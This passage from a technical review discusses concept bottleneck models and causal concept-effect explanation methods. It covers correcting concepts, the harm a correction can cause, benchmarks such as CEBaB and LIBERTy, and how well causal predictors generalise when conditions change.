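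Overwriting the cough score is a do-intervention inside the model, but the doctor has only learned something about the patient, so the model should update the other concepts by conditioning on what she learned.

Conditioning doesn't require knowing the direction of the causal arrow. The table adds a second graph, in which coughing causes smoking. With suitable probabilities, this graph fits exactly the same data.

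| Graph | "Smoker" after learning of the cough | "Smoker" after do(cough) |
|---|---|---|
| Smoker → cough | 0.72 | 0.30 |
| Cough → smoker | 0.72 | 0.72 |

A model that has learned how often smoking and coughing occur together can fill in the first column without a causal graph, but it needs one to fill in the second.

The two graph-based architectures described earlier, Causal Concept Graph Models and Causally Reliable CBMs, send corrections only along the arrows. With the true graph, either would leave "smoker" at 0.3 after the doctor's correction. Their good results came from tests that started by correcting concepts at or near the top of the graph, where the difference between conditioning and intervening matters less. For example, correcting "smoker" gives "cough" a probability of 0.6 either way. In general, the two operations agree if every cause of a corrected concept has already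 been corrected and there are no hidden common causes.

### Spreading a correction by correlation

Vandenhirtz, Laguna and colleagues (2024), in *Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, built a model that conditions on corrections. For each image, it predicts an average score μ for every concept and a covariance matrix Σ, which describes how the remaining uncertainty about one concept relates to the uncertainty about another. If a user moves the scores of the corrected concepts, S, from μ_S to η_S, the other scores move to

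μ_rest + Σ_rest,S · Σ_S,S⁻¹ · (η_S − μ_S).

Suppose a model fails to recognise that a yellow warbler's body is yellow. Its score for "yellow body" is −1 (a probability of 27%) and its score for "yellow crown" is −0.5 (38%), with variances of 1 and a covariance of 0.8. The method moves the corrected body score as far towards the truth as a 99% confidence region allows, which here is 2.58. The crown's score then rises by 0.8 × 2.58 = 2.06, to 1.56 (83%). When f reruns, it receives a plain "yes" for the yellow body and the 83% probability for the yellow crown.

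Before any corrections, the stochastic model was about as accurate as the alternatives. On the bird data, it reached 69.9% accuracy, compared with 67.7% for a CBM with yes-or-no concepts. With a few corrections, it improved faster than the other models on birds, small photographs and artificial data. An older design, which predicts each concept from the ones before it, also uses corrections to update other concepts. It took 15 times as long to run and caught up only when nearly every concept was correct.

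When the concept set is incomplete, many models carry the missing information in a side channel that corrections don't reach. In *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) include the side channel in the covariance matrix, so that correcting a concept also updates the side channel's unnamed variables. With only 22 bird concepts, their model was 68.2% accurate before corrections, compared with 49.0% for the original stochastic model. With all 22 corrected, its accuracy passed 90%, compared with 84.9% for a linear classifier given only the true concepts.

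This responsiveness depended on training. When Marcou and colleagues enlarged the side channel from 20 to 500 variables and left out the loss that penalises errors after correction, correcting concepts hardly changed the accuracy. Spreading a correction also helps only if the learned correlations are good, and on a set of animal photographs the first few corrections made the concept predictions slightly worse on average.

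### Spreading a correction by causal graph

In *Causal Neural Probabilistic Circuits*, Chen and Zhao (2026) treat a correction as a do-intervention. Their model needs a causal graph of the concepts and the answer. They assume that there are no hidden common causes, that the concepts contain everything needed for the answer, and that no concept is an effect of the answer. A neural network predicts the concepts from the image, and a probabilistic circuit, which is a network of sums and products built from the graph, computes exact probabilities, including those under do-interventions.

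After a correction, the two parts give different probabilities for the remaining concepts. The network's reflect the image but not the effects of the correction. The circuit's reflect those effects but not the image. Chen and Zhao combine them with a weighted geometric mean,

p(concepts) ∝ p_network^(1−α) · p_circuit^α,

and then average the predicted answer over the combined probabilities. Suppose a doctor corrects "smoker" to "yes", the network gives "cough" 0.1 and the circuit gives it 0.6. With α = 0.9, the result is about 0.54. If she corrects the cough instead, the circuit leaves "smoker" at its rate in the population.

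Chen and Zhao's model had only a small advantage on ordinary test data. It led at every number of corrections on a task of adding two handwritten digits, but all the models, including the stochastic CBM, did about equally well on two textbook networks and a set of celebrity faces. The differences were large when Chen and Zhao turned the test images upside down, which reduced concept accuracy on the digits from over 92% to below 20%. With one correction, their model beat the next best by 23 percentage points on the digits, and with two corrections it led by 24 points on the faces.

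For these altered images they set α to 0.9, so the model relied on the circuit and mostly ignored the network, which had stopped working. They also corrected the concepts from the top of the graph downwards, so they had corrected all of a concept's causes before they corrected the concept itself. In that order, conditioning and do-interventions give the same probabilities in the circuit. The results are therefore good evidence that a second source of information about how concepts relate helps, but they cannot show that a do-intervention spreads corrections better than conditioning. A test that corrected effects before causes, like the cough before the smoking, could show whether it does.

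### When a correct correction does harm

Verghese and colleagues give a definition of harm. Let R(S) be the model's expected loss after a user sets the concepts in S to their true values, with any side channel held fixed. The harm of correcting S is

η(S) = R(S) − R(∅),

where R(∅) is the loss with no corrections. A positive value means that the corrections made the predictions worse on average. Harm can occur after a user has corrected every concept (endpoint harm) or only some of them (partial harm). Partial harm matters more in practice, because few users will check hundreds of concepts.

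Correcting a concept to its true value can make f's prediction wrong. Suppose a model separates crows from gulls by the single concept "black wings", and one image in ten is a photographic negative. In the negatives, the model scores black wings as white and white wings as black. Its side channel records that the image is a negative, and f has learned to reverse the wing score in those cases, so every prediction is right. If a user then corrects the wrong wing scores, the side channel still marks those images as negatives, so f reverses the corrected scores and one prediction in ten becomes wrong.

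This model meets both of Espinosa Zarlenga's conditions for benign leakage, sufficiency and localisation. The theorem by Verghese and colleagues mentioned earlier is a general result of this kind. For any concept error rate p below one half, they construct a case where localisation holds exactly, sufficiency fails only by the entropy of p (close to zero when errors are rare), and correcting the concept raises the expected squared error by any chosen amount. The error can grow without limit only if the scale of the answer can too. For a classifier with yes-or-no concept scores, a correction changes only the cases where the score was wrong, so accuracy can fall by at most p.

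One experiment measured how often corrections cause harm by training hybrid models, which have a side channel, on the bird photographs with 80 different sets of 50 concepts. The concepts were then corrected one at a time in 512 random orders. Without special training, correcting all 50 concepts increased the average loss by 0.0198. With endpoint training, which adds Espinosa Zarlenga's penalty for errors after a full correction, it decreased the loss by 0.0019. Even so, in 91.2% of the correction orders, the model at some point did worse than with no corrections.

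Their remedy penalises each harmful step. During training, it picks a random set of corrected concepts, corrects one more and adds

max(0, loss after the extra correction − loss before it).

This penalty adjusts f and the side channel but not the concept scores, so the model can't reduce the penalty by distorting the concepts. Combined with endpoint training, it reduced the share of orders with a harmful state to 51.4%. Accuracy without corrections barely changed, at 78.1% compared with 78.2%.

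These percentages count any increase in loss, however small. The worst increase along an order averaged 0.0054 with endpoint training and 0.0004 with the added penalty. These figures are also averages over all the test images, so they don't show how many individual birds the model got wrong after a correction. A user who corrects the most uncertain concepts first might do better than one who corrects concepts in a random order.

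Verghese and colleagues found that corrections did more harm when the concept set left out more relevant information. They suggest that f learns to rely on particular combinations of concept scores and side-channel values, and that a correction can create a combination that was rare or absent in training. A correction can do this even when the concept set is complete, for example if a user corrects a warbler's body to yellow but leaves its crown black. Spreading the correction to the crown might then prevent harm as well as save the user work.

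### Correctors who make mistakes

The experiments so far used true labels, but a real corrector is sometimes wrong. *Measuring What Matters* examines this with cartoon robots of two fictional types, which differ in body features such as foot shape. A simulated expert identifies each feature correctly 80% of the time, and a language model shown the picture is right about as often. The table gives the accuracy of an ordinary CBM whose concepts include everything the true rule uses. A black-box network reached 88%.

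| Corrector | No corrections | Up to one | Up to three | All concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True labels | 84.5% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 92.0% |
| Simulated expert | 84.5% | 88.6% | 86.6% | 86.0% |
| Language model | 84.5% | 83.9% | 83.5% | 83.6% |

The simulated expert helped most when it made only one correction. Further corrections probably overwrote many scores that were already right. The language model was as accurate as the expert overall, but its corrections didn't help because it could only guess whether a robot had knees. The concept bottleneck model was also bad at this concept and needed correcting on it most often. When the researchers swapped the two correctors' answers about knees, the language model's corrections helped and the expert's no longer did.

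Automatically generated concept labels caused a worse problem. With labels from a text-image model, replacing every score with its label reduced the CBM's accuracy from 71.9% to 53.6%. Rounding the CBM's own scores to yes or no reduced accuracy by a similar amount, so the loss came mainly from erasing leaked information.

A missing concept also limits what corrections can do. When the list covered only the foot shapes seen in training, 40% of the test robots had an unlisted shape. Even with every listed concept correct, the CBM reached 85.7%, still below the black box.

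One way to use a fallible expert's correction is to treat it as evidence and update the model's probability. Suppose a model gives a bone spur a probability of 0.9, and a radiologist who is right 80% of the time says there is none. If their errors are unrelated, the odds fall from 9 to 1 to 2.25 to 1, so the spur still has a probability of 0.69. Replacing the score with zero would discard the model's evidence, which is stronger than the radiologist's. Vandenhirtz and colleagues list the user's uncertainty as future work.

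A model can also hand over to a person only the cases where it is unsure, as some recent concept models do. *Measuring What Matters* tests this on handwritten sudoku boards, where 27 concepts record whether each row, column and block is valid. At a required accuracy of 99%, the CBM could classify 80% of the boards alone and 84% when a perfect checker verified up to three concepts on each remaining board. Verifying all 27 raised this to 88%, but the estimated saving after subtracting the checker's work was lower than with three. These estimates are noisy.

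### Simulated clinicians and corrected reasoning

Medical papers still mostly simulate the clinician's corrections. *Less Annotation, More Interpretation* (2026) replaces wrong concept predictions in cancer images with true labels. This raised the AUC by 0.139 for lung nodules but by only 0.011 for breast masses. The paper describes the test as idealised because it assumes someone already knows which predictions are wrong.

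*NeRD* (2026) applies corrections to a model that writes out its reasoning before diagnosing a skin lesion. The method replaces false concept statements in that reasoning with true ones, then has the model generate the diagnosis again. Accuracy rose from 80.8% to 85.8% after corrections to 73 cases, with an average of 2.3 corrections per case.

The paper calls this clinician intervention, but the corrections again came from the labels. The procedure also edited only cases with a wrong diagnosis, so it could not turn a right answer into a wrong one. A clinician wouldn't know in advance which diagnoses were wrong. Unlike the f of a strict bottleneck, a language model also need not base its answer on the corrected statements.

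### What happened when people made the corrections

The best evidence on how real people correct these models comes from two studies in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2025). In the first, 12 dermatology doctors and trainees each diagnosed ten skin images with help from a CBM that was right on 70% of them. They could move a slider for each concept and watch the model's diagnosis change. In the second, 104 people, mostly university staff and students, played blackjack with a CBM that read the cards and suggested moves.

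Seven of the 12 clinicians used the sliders, making 93 changes. About half looked like corrections, and the rest looked like experiments, such as moving a slider partway or moving the same one repeatedly. Only 14 changes altered the model's diagnosis. Clinicians who used the sliders were right 78.6% of the time, and those who didn't were right 78.0% of the time. Chance could easily explain this difference.

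The clinicians' changes generally maintained or improved the accuracy of the concept scores but mostly did not improve the model's diagnoses. Furby and colleagues conclude that the model did not weight the concepts as the clinicians did. In the blackjack study, people's changes to the concepts helped the model only when it often misread the cards, and made its suggestions worse when it read them almost perfectly.

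The sliders also affected how often people agreed with the model. Clinicians who used them agreed with its first diagnosis on 66% of the images they had adjusted, while those who didn't use them agreed on 82%. Since the model was right on only 70%, Furby and colleagues think the sliders helped clinicians trust it about as much as it deserved. Blackjack players instead agreed with the model more often in games where they changed a concept (87%) than in other games (77%), but their accuracy did not improve significantly. Simply seeing the concepts did improve their accuracy compared with seeing only the suggested move.

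People chose whether to use the sliders, so those who did may have differed from the rest or faced harder cases. The clinical study was also very small. A rough 95% interval for the difference in accuracy, based on the study's standard errors, runs from 9 percentage points worse to 11 points better, so the benefit could be as large as many of those in the simulations.

Furby and colleagues also describe an earlier system that recommended documents using concepts its users could edit. Those edits improved the accuracy of its recommendations by 20% to 47%. People may make better corrections in that setting because they know their own interests, whereas a clinician can misjudge whether a lesion is a "plaque".

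## Whether a concept's effect on an existing black box can be measured

A user can correct a concept only if the model has a place to enter the correction. An employer who screens applications with a language model bought from a vendor usually has no such place. She can send the model a CV and read its verdict. To find out how much an applicant's gender affects the verdict, she has to change the gender in the CV and send it again.

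She then has to decide what else to change. If she only replaces "she" with "he", she measures how the model responds to gender when education and experience stay the same. But suppose that, among these applicants, men find it easier to get a higher degree. As a man, the same person might have earned a master's degree instead of a bachelor's and listed it on his CV. If she changes the degree too, she measures gender's total effect on the verdict, including its effect through education.

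Both are model-side effects, but they are different estimands, so she has to choose one. The first suits an audit of whether a model penalises the word "she". The second suits someone who wants to know how women fare overall, but it requires a causal graph of the applicants. It therefore depends on the causal structure of the world again, even though the question is only about a model.

### The causal concept effect

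Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, treat concepts as causes of an image and the image as the only thing that affects the classifier's output. A generative process g turns the concepts and some noise into an image I, and the classifier f turns the image into an answer. For a yes-or-no concept C, the causal concept effect is

CaCE = E[f(I) | do(C = 1)] − E[f(I) | do(C = 0)],

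where E averages over the images that g would produce. Anyone with access to f can run it as often as they like, so the difficulty lies in g. Pasting the same picture of a car into many photographs is one process, and photographing real streets with and without cars is another. The same classifier can have a different effect under each.

Under their definition, a concept's effect is how much the output changes when only that concept is changed, as in the employer's first test. Suppose cars and bicycles often appear together in the training photographs, but the classifier recognises bicycles without using the cars. Editing out the cars would leave its "bicycle" output unchanged, so the effect of "car" would be zero despite the correlation.

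An average can hide what happens in a single case, so later work also uses an individual version. For an input x in which the concept has the value c,

ICaCE(x) = E[f(X) | do(C = c′, U = u)] − f(x).

U stands for the background factors behind the input, and u for their values when x was produced. The formula compares the model's output for this CV with its output for the CV the same person would have written if the concept had been c′.

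Nobody can observe that second CV, and the same problem arises with most images. To measure the effect of "male" on a classifier that recognises doctors, a researcher would need a second version of each photograph, showing a woman in the same clothes and position. Goyal and colleagues trained a generative model to produce such pairs. They caution that this model can learn the same correlations as the classifier, so it may add a car to an image when only a bicycle was requested.

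### Concept activation vectors

TCAV is a popular shortcut that leaves the input unchanged. A researcher collects the network's activations for images with and without a concept and trains a linear classifier to separate the two groups. The direction in which the classifier's score rises fastest is the concept activation vector, v. TCAV then computes ∇f · v, the rate at which the network's output rises as the activations move along v. The usual score is the share of a class's images for which this rate is positive.

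Goyal and colleagues tested TCAV on pictures of a single coloured bar, which a network had to classify as horizontal or vertical. In one dataset, colour was unrelated to orientation. In the other, 90% of the horizontal bars were red and 90% of the vertical bars were green. Both networks learned to ignore colour. Their output stayed the same when the researchers changed only a bar's colour, so the true effect of colour was zero. TCAV gave colour a score of zero on the balanced data and 1.0, the maximum, on the biased data.

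They attribute this to the correlation between colour and orientation. A network that doesn't need colour has probably discarded most of it by the layer the researcher examines. The best remaining clue to "green" is then "vertical", which is right 90% of the time. The vector labelled "green" therefore points towards "vertical", and moving along it raises the network's output for "vertical". As a result, TCAV reports the network's real sensitivity to "vertical" as sensitivity to "green".

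Probes have a similar weakness, and they don't show whether the network uses the concept at all.

### Reviews that people edited

Testing such methods on real text requires pairs of texts that differ in one concept. For *CEBaB*, Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022) paid crowdworkers to edit 2,299 restaurant reviews, changing one of four aspects (food, service, ambiance or noise) while keeping everything else the same. With the edits, the collection has 15,089 texts. Five other people rated each text from one to five stars.

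In a simplified example, a reviewer praises the lobster and the decor but complains about a rude waiter, and the review gets four stars. If an editor changes the review to say the lobster was terrible, the rating drops to two. A researcher can estimate the individual effect of food on any classifier by running it on both versions and subtracting one output from the other. She can then check whether an explanation method predicts that effect without seeing the edited review.

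Most of the methods that Abraham and colleagues tested did not outperform a simple baseline. The baseline looks for another customer's review with the desired combination of aspects and compares the classifier's outputs on the two reviews.

The four aspects suit this kind of editing because they have little influence on each other. Food quality, for example, has little effect on noise. Changing one aspect alone therefore gives much the same result as also changing whatever it influences. That would not be true of gender and education in a CV, because gender can influence education.

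### Texts from a known causal model

Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERTy*, avoid the guesswork by writing the causal model first and generating the texts from it. Their three datasets consist of CVs, posts from patients describing their symptoms, and interviews in which nurses give personal and job details, from which a model has to predict their risk of violence at work. For each text and its counterfactual, they:

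1. draw random noise and use the equations of a structural causal model to set the value of every concept;
2. give those values to GPT-4o, along with a persona and a story template, and have it write the text with no randomness in its choice of words;
3. change one concept, keep all the noise, the persona and the template, and recompute every concept that depends on the changed one;
4. have GPT-4o write the text again from the new values.

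In the CV data, education equals 0.4 × (race + age + gender) plus noise, rounded to a whole number from 0 (high school) to 3 (doctorate). A white woman aged 33 to 44 is coded 2 for race, 1 for age and 0 for gender. With noise of 0.2, her score is 1.4, which rounds to a bachelor's degree. Changing her gender code to 1, for a man, and keeping the same noise gives 1.8, a master's degree. With noise of 0.6, the result would be a master's degree for either gender. In one published pair from the nurse data, changing the nurse from a man to a woman also changes the department from psychiatry to intensive care, because department depends on gender in that model.

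These equations are artificial. Toker and colleagues argue that this doesn't matter, because an explanation should be faithful to the model it explains, whether or not that model has learned anything true about the world. That is a good defence of LIBERTy as a test of explanation methods, since it compares every method with the same known answer. But it doesn't help the employer if she wants the total effect of gender on her own screening model. That effect depends on how gender affects education among her applicants, so a wrong equation would give her a wrong estimate.

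The paired texts also differ in ways outside the listed concepts. In one published example, the only intended change is that a patient no longer feels slightly weak, but the second text also adds a remark about how fulfilling she finds her job. Toker and colleagues count GPT-4o's writing as part of the causal model, which makes the measured effect exact by definition, but some of that effect may come from incidental wording. Thirteen annotators checked samples and found that the texts conveyed 94% of the intended concept values overall and 85% in the CVs.

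### How well explanation methods predict the effects

Toker and colleagues tested eight methods on five models. The error averages three measures of distance between the predicted and reference effects, and zero is perfect. Order-faithfulness measures how often a method correctly identifies which of two changes raises a given output more, and 1 is perfect. If no effects were tied, guessing would score about 0.5. The table shows averages over the models and datasets for five of the methods.

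| Method | How it estimates the effect | Error | Order-faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task-trained matching | Compares the text with similar ones that have the new concept value, using a network fine-tuned on the task to judge similarity | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| Concept matching | Does the same, but judges similarity by the other concepts | 0.44 | 0.69 |
| General matching | Does the same with an off-the-shelf sentence model | 0.49 | 0.65 |
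| Language-model edit | Compares the text with a rewrite by Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| Concept erasure (disease data only) | Removes the concept from the model's activations | 0.65 | 0.46 |

Matching and rewriting both compare outputs from the original model. The second network or language model only selects or supplies the input text, so the results describe the black box itself, with some error.

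The averages make task-trained matching look more reliable for black boxes than it is. Its similarity network is a fine-tuned DeBERTa, a small language model, and so is one of the five models it explains. Its error was 0.16 on that model but 0.48 on GPT-4o. For GPT-4o on CVs, language-model edits had a lower error than matching (0.43 against 0.50), although matching ordered the effects slightly better.

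The benchmark also included ConceptSHAP, which ranks concepts by overall importance and here used concept activation vectors. It ordered pairs of concepts correctly only 33% to 45% of the time, depending on the dataset. On the same three models, task-trained matching was correct about 85% to 92% of the time.

Earlier work found that language-model edits worked best on the restaurant reviews. Toker and colleagues think the ranking reversed in LIBERTy because the earlier reference reviews were small human edits, which a language model imitates well. LIBERTy's reference texts also reflect the consequences of the change, and Gemini was told which concepts might be affected, but not how. The texts available for matching came from the same causal model as the reference texts, so they already contained the right patterns.

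This is probably only part of the reason. In the disease data, only two of the seven symptoms affect another symptom, so edits to the other five have no consequences to miss. Yet language-model edits did worst on this dataset, with an error of 0.67 and an order-faithfulness of 0.36. They did better on the CVs, where many concepts depend on education. Differences in writing may also matter, because GPT-4o rewrote the whole text for each reference pair, while Gemini edited an existing text.

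The two benchmarks also measure different effects. An edit that changes only gender gives a poor estimate of gender's total effect, but it may give a good estimate of gender's effect with education held fixed.

Toker and colleagues also used the pairs to measure how sensitive each model is to each concept. They added up the absolute changes in the probabilities of all possible answers, so a score of 0.4 means that 20 percentage points of probability moved from some answers to others. On CVs, GPT-4o scored 0.21 for gender, 0.36 for age and 0.42 for race, all well below the effects in the causal model. The researchers suggest that GPT-4o's developers trained it to ignore demographic details.

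The other scores fit this less well. GPT-4o was about as insensitive to certificates (0.23) and volunteering (0.25) as to gender. In the nurse data, its score for race was 0.72, above the true effect of 0.48 and higher than the other four models' scores. The tested models are of the GPT-4o generation, and three are small fine-tuned networks, so these scores are weak evidence about current systems.

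### A headache that changes the diagnosis

In the disease data, the answer causes the concepts. The causal model first picks migraine, sinusitis or influenza, and the disease then determines the symptoms. A classifier has to infer the disease from the symptoms, as in the earlier swelling example.

Changing the patient's headache shifted all five models' disease predictions. The scores ranged from 0.36 for Llama 3.1 to 0.53 for T5. GPT-4o scored 0.37, which means about 18 percentage points of probability moved between diseases. Toker and colleagues leave the true effect blank for this dataset because the disease comes before the symptoms. Under their equations the true effect is zero, since giving someone a headache does not change which disease they have.

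The models should respond to headaches, as they do. For a patient with no congestion or light sensitivity, whose other symptoms leave the three diseases equally likely, the published equations and Bayes' rule imply that the probability of migraine should rise from under a quarter with no headache to about half with a mild one. A classifier whose response matched the true causal effect would ignore headaches and therefore diagnose less accurately.

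This affects how to read the comparison with true effects in the CV data. There, the concepts cause the applicant's quality, so a good predictor should respond to them about as strongly as quality itself does. Applying the same standard to the disease data would penalize every useful classifier. An auditor needs to know the direction of causation between the concepts and the outcome before judging a model by how closely its sensitivities match real effects.

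### Inferring a graph of the model's reasoning

The methods described so far measure one concept at a time. In *LLM Explainability with Counterfactual Chains and Causal Graphs*, Nussbaum-Hoffer, Calderon and colleagues (2026) try to recover a whole graph of how a language model gets from a text to an answer. The arrows in this graph run from the text to the concepts the model perceives in it, and from those concepts to the prediction, whereas in LIBERTy they run from concepts to the text and then to the prediction.

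The language model under study classifies the texts, proposes concepts that distinguish the classes, and records for each text which classes each concept supports. A headache, for example, might support both migraine and sinusitis.

Real texts cover few combinations of concepts, so the model also rewrites them in chains. At each step, it tries to strengthen or weaken the link between one concept and one class. The method keeps the rewrite if it made the intended change and no more than one or two other concepts changed. Otherwise, the model gets up to five more attempts, with feedback. Each original text goes through 11 rounds of this. A causal discovery algorithm that allows loops then finds the graph, under the rule that the prediction can't cause anything else.

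Nussbaum-Hoffer and colleagues applied this to Gemini 2 Flash, Qwen3-14B and gpt-oss-20b. Nobody knows the true graph, so they tested whether a variable's direct causes in the learned graph predict it better than other sets of concepts do. The table shows how often a simple classifier reproduced the language model's answer.

| Model | Disease: direct causes | Disease: other sets, average | Film reviews: direct causes | Film reviews: other sets, average |
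|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2 Flash | 67% | 61% | 80% | 77% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 67% | 59% | 84% | 78% |
| Qwen3-14B | 63% | 56% | 80% | 75% |

The direct causes beat the average every time, but this comparison is lenient because the average includes sets that leave out useful concepts. Even with the direct causes, the classifier got about a third of each model's diagnoses wrong. Much of what decides the diagnosis is therefore missing from the graph or too complicated for a simple classifier.

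The LIBERTy texts are based on seven symptoms, but two of them, headache and dizziness, are missing from all three disease graphs. The method discards concepts that rarely separate the classes, and a headache is consistent with all three diseases. But its severity is still informative, and the models tested in LIBERTy responded to it.

Good prediction also can't show which way an arrow points, because a chain and a fork can produce the same data. The rewrites would allow a stricter test. If the graph is right, rewriting a concept that directly causes the prediction should change the model's answer, and rewriting an unconnected concept should not.

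It is harder to tell here than with matching whether the graph describes the original model. All the answers come from that model, but it gives the concept values in response to separate prompts to annotate the text, and it may not use those concepts when it makes a diagnosis. It is safest to read the graph as a summary of how the model's annotations relate to its diagnoses. Nussbaum-Hoffer and colleagues acknowledge that a language model's annotations and stated reasons may not be faithful.

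For their third task, they had the models choose the better of two answers to a question. The models changed their choice in over 30% of cases when the two answers swapped places. Measuring this effect did not require a graph, because swapping the answers does not change their content.

### Mediation analysis in a stand-in

Another approach is to build a second model that behaves like the black box but has concepts inside it. A causal proxy model, for example, learns from edited texts to imitate how a text classifier responds when a concept changes. A researcher can then change the concept inside the proxy.

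*Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models* (Rountree, Verma and colleagues, 2026) keeps part of the original model. Its Causal Concept Wrapper Network (CCW-Net) converts a frozen network's activations into one vector per concept. The vector's length, between 0 and 1, records whether the concept is present, and its direction records how the concept appears. A new output layer, h, replaces the original one and computes the answer from these vectors alone.

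They borrow from mediation analysis, which economists and epidemiologists use to split an effect into the routes it takes. Gender's effect on a hiring verdict, for instance, might run partly through education and partly through experience. In general,

total effect = direct effect + Σⱼ (effect through route j) + interactions.

In CCW-Net, the concept vectors are the routes. The direct effect is zero by design because the input can't reach the answer any other way. Training adds three main requirements to the usual penalties for wrong answers and wrong concepts:

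- **Necessity:** switching on an absent concept should leave the output unchanged.
- **Sufficiency:** the separate contributions of the present concepts should add up to the right output, so that h(0) + Σⱼ Δⱼ = Y. Here h(0) is the output with every concept off, and Δⱼ is how much it changes when only concept j is on.
- **Independence:** the contributions of all the concepts should add up to the total change, with no interactions.

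The first requirement is odd for an explanation that people might want to correct. A user who switches on a concept the network missed wants the answer to change, but training has made the output layer insensitive to a very similar edit. The requirement also differs from the causal concept effect, which can be large even when the concept is absent.

To evaluate the wrapper, Rountree and colleagues measured how much of the effect on its output passes through concepts that are present. For the first two tasks, they mixed concept vectors from similar real inputs and recorded how the output changed. For the birds, they set each concept to "absent" in turn. CW-Net, in the last column, is an earlier wrapper with one number per concept.

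| Task | CCW-Net | Same design without the causal requirements | Comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft control | 94.5% | 88.1% | 50.0% (CW-Net) |
| Car racing game | 89.8% | 87.5% | 33.1% (CW-Net) |
| Bird species | not run | 91.3% | 41.6% (CBM) |

Two of the four aircraft concepts and one of the three driving concepts are present at any time, so CW-Net's figures are what we would expect if the effect were spread evenly over all the concepts. Yet CW-Net predicted its concepts with at least 90% accuracy. Accurately predicted concepts can therefore be a poor guide to what drives the output, even when the output depends only on those concepts.

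Most of the improvement comes from the design. The causal requirements added 6.4 percentage points on the aircraft task and 2.3 on the driving task, with overlapping 95% intervals on both. The bird result involves no causal training. In the bird CBM, more than half of the effect came from attributes labelled absent. Setting their scores to zero changed the output, so small differences between low scores must have affected it, which is consistent with leakage.

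The results also depend on clean labels. In separate experiments on the aircraft task, giving 10% of the examples wrong concept labels cut the share of the effect that passed through present concepts from 97.3% to 71.6%. Concept accuracy barely changed, from 96.4% to 96.2%.

Rountree and colleagues state that these are effects within the wrapper. The original network's output layer is gone, so the table doesn't show which concepts the original relied on. On the driving task, the wrapper had clearer concepts than CW-Net but was a less exact copy, with a squared error in choosing actions of 0.0419 compared with 0.0015, although both could complete the track. To apply the wrapper's explanations to the original, someone would have to change a concept in the input, run both models and check that their outputs change in the same way.

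## Where a predictive concept model fails: changed conditions, fairness and advice

Someone can measure a concept's effect on a model exactly and still not know whether the model will work in a new hospital, whether it treats people fairly, or what a rejected applicant should do next. The answers can depend, to different degrees, on what causes what outside the model.

### Changed backgrounds and noisy images

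A model that relies on an accidental correlation works only as long as the correlation lasts. To test this, Koh and colleagues cut the birds out of their photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds. In the training images, each species had its own kind of background, so all the robins might appear against the sky. In the test images, the team reshuffled the pairings, so the robins might all be on grass. The table compares each model's error rate on these test images with its error rate on the original photographs.

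| Model | Original photographs | Changed backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 17.5% | 62.7% |
| Joint CBM | 19.9% | 48.2% |
| Sequential CBM | 24.3% | 49.6% |
| Independent CBM | 24.0% | 48.2% |

The bottleneck models did badly, but the ordinary network did worse. In the training images, the background identified the species perfectly but was a poor clue to a concept like "black wings", because many species share that concept and each had a different background. Concept errors therefore rose only from about 3% to 7%.

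None of these models had a causal graph. Their advantage came from the choice of concepts, and Koh and colleagues say they would not expect an arbitrary set of concepts to help. A causal graph linking the concepts wouldn't necessarily help, since the Causally Reliable CBM (C²BM) had the right graph in the coloured-digit test and still failed on the reversed images.

Corrections should be especially useful on unfamiliar images, since a doctor can often read a noisy X-ray that a model can't. *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning* tests this by adding black and white specks to the test images and then correcting the concepts. Once every concept was correct, an ordinary CBM was as accurate on noisy images as on clean ones, but a concept embedding model stayed well below its accuracy on clean images.

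Correcting a concept in an ordinary CBM replaces its score with a fixed number, so after enough corrections nothing from the noisy image remains. In an embedding model, a correction only selects the vector for "present" or the one for "absent", and both come from the image. These vectors carry information that the named concepts leave out, which helps on clean images. On noisy ones, they take values that the final stage never met in training, and no correction removes them. The paper calls this leakage poisoning. (The harmful partial corrections described earlier can happen on familiar images too.)

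The proposed remedy, MixCEM, builds each concept's vector from two parts:

fixed vector + (1 − H) × vector from the image.

The fixed vector is the same for every image, and H is the entropy, in bits, of the concept's predicted probability. At a probability of 0.5, H is 1 and the image-specific part disappears. At 0.99, H is 0.08 and 92% of that part remains. The model therefore uses the extra information mainly when the predicted probability is close to 0 or 1.

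When the models had only a tenth of the animal concepts, MixCEM's accuracy on noisy photographs after corrections was up to about 48% higher than the embedding model's. Without corrections, the gain was small. With a quarter of the bird concepts, both models correctly identified about 74% of clean photographs. Corrupting 5% of the pixels cut this to 29.7% for MixCEM and 24.1% for the embedding model. MixCEM also did better on the changed backgrounds when concepts were missing. But its safeguard depends on the model's uncertainty being high, and a misleading background could lead to a wrong prediction with high confidence.

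### Whether causes are safer inputs

De Felice and colleagues expect models that rely on real causes to work better when conditions change. The usual argument is that the probability of the outcome given its direct causes stays the same when something else changes, so a model that uses only those causes should still work.

In *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (2024), Nastl and Hardt tested this question on 16 prediction tasks covering health, employment, education, benefits and voting. In one task, a model had to predict diabetes in people of a different race from those in its training data. Four features were clearly causes: sex, education, marital status and former smoking. The full set of 25 also included effects of diabetes, such as high blood pressure. In all 16 tasks, models using every feature were more accurate than models using only the causes, on both familiar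 and unfamiliar groups. Adding only effects of the outcome to the causes also improved accuracy on unfamiliar groups.

Nastl and Hardt do not dispute the theory, but they doubt that real tabular data meet its conditions. The theory gives a worst-case guarantee, which assumes that features can change by any amount, the data include every direct cause, and the mechanism behind the outcome stays fixed.

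Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025) replied in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, which looked at three tasks where the gap was largest. Many of the supposed causes, such as place of birth in the income task, were among the features whose relationship to the outcome changed most between groups. Many of the other features were stable. Either some of the "causes" were not causes, or the data left out common causes.

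They also simulated a case where the causal model wins. A simplified version of their equation is

y = x + s·r + noise,

where x, r and the noise are independent with a variance of 1, and s is 1 in training. A model that uses both features has an average squared error of 1, and a model that uses only x has an error of 2. If s becomes −1, the first model's error jumps to 5 and the second's stays at 2. Machlanski and colleagues call r non-causal, but in their equation it helps to produce y. The simulation is therefore better evidence for using stable features than for using causal ones.

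### What a robust agent must have learned

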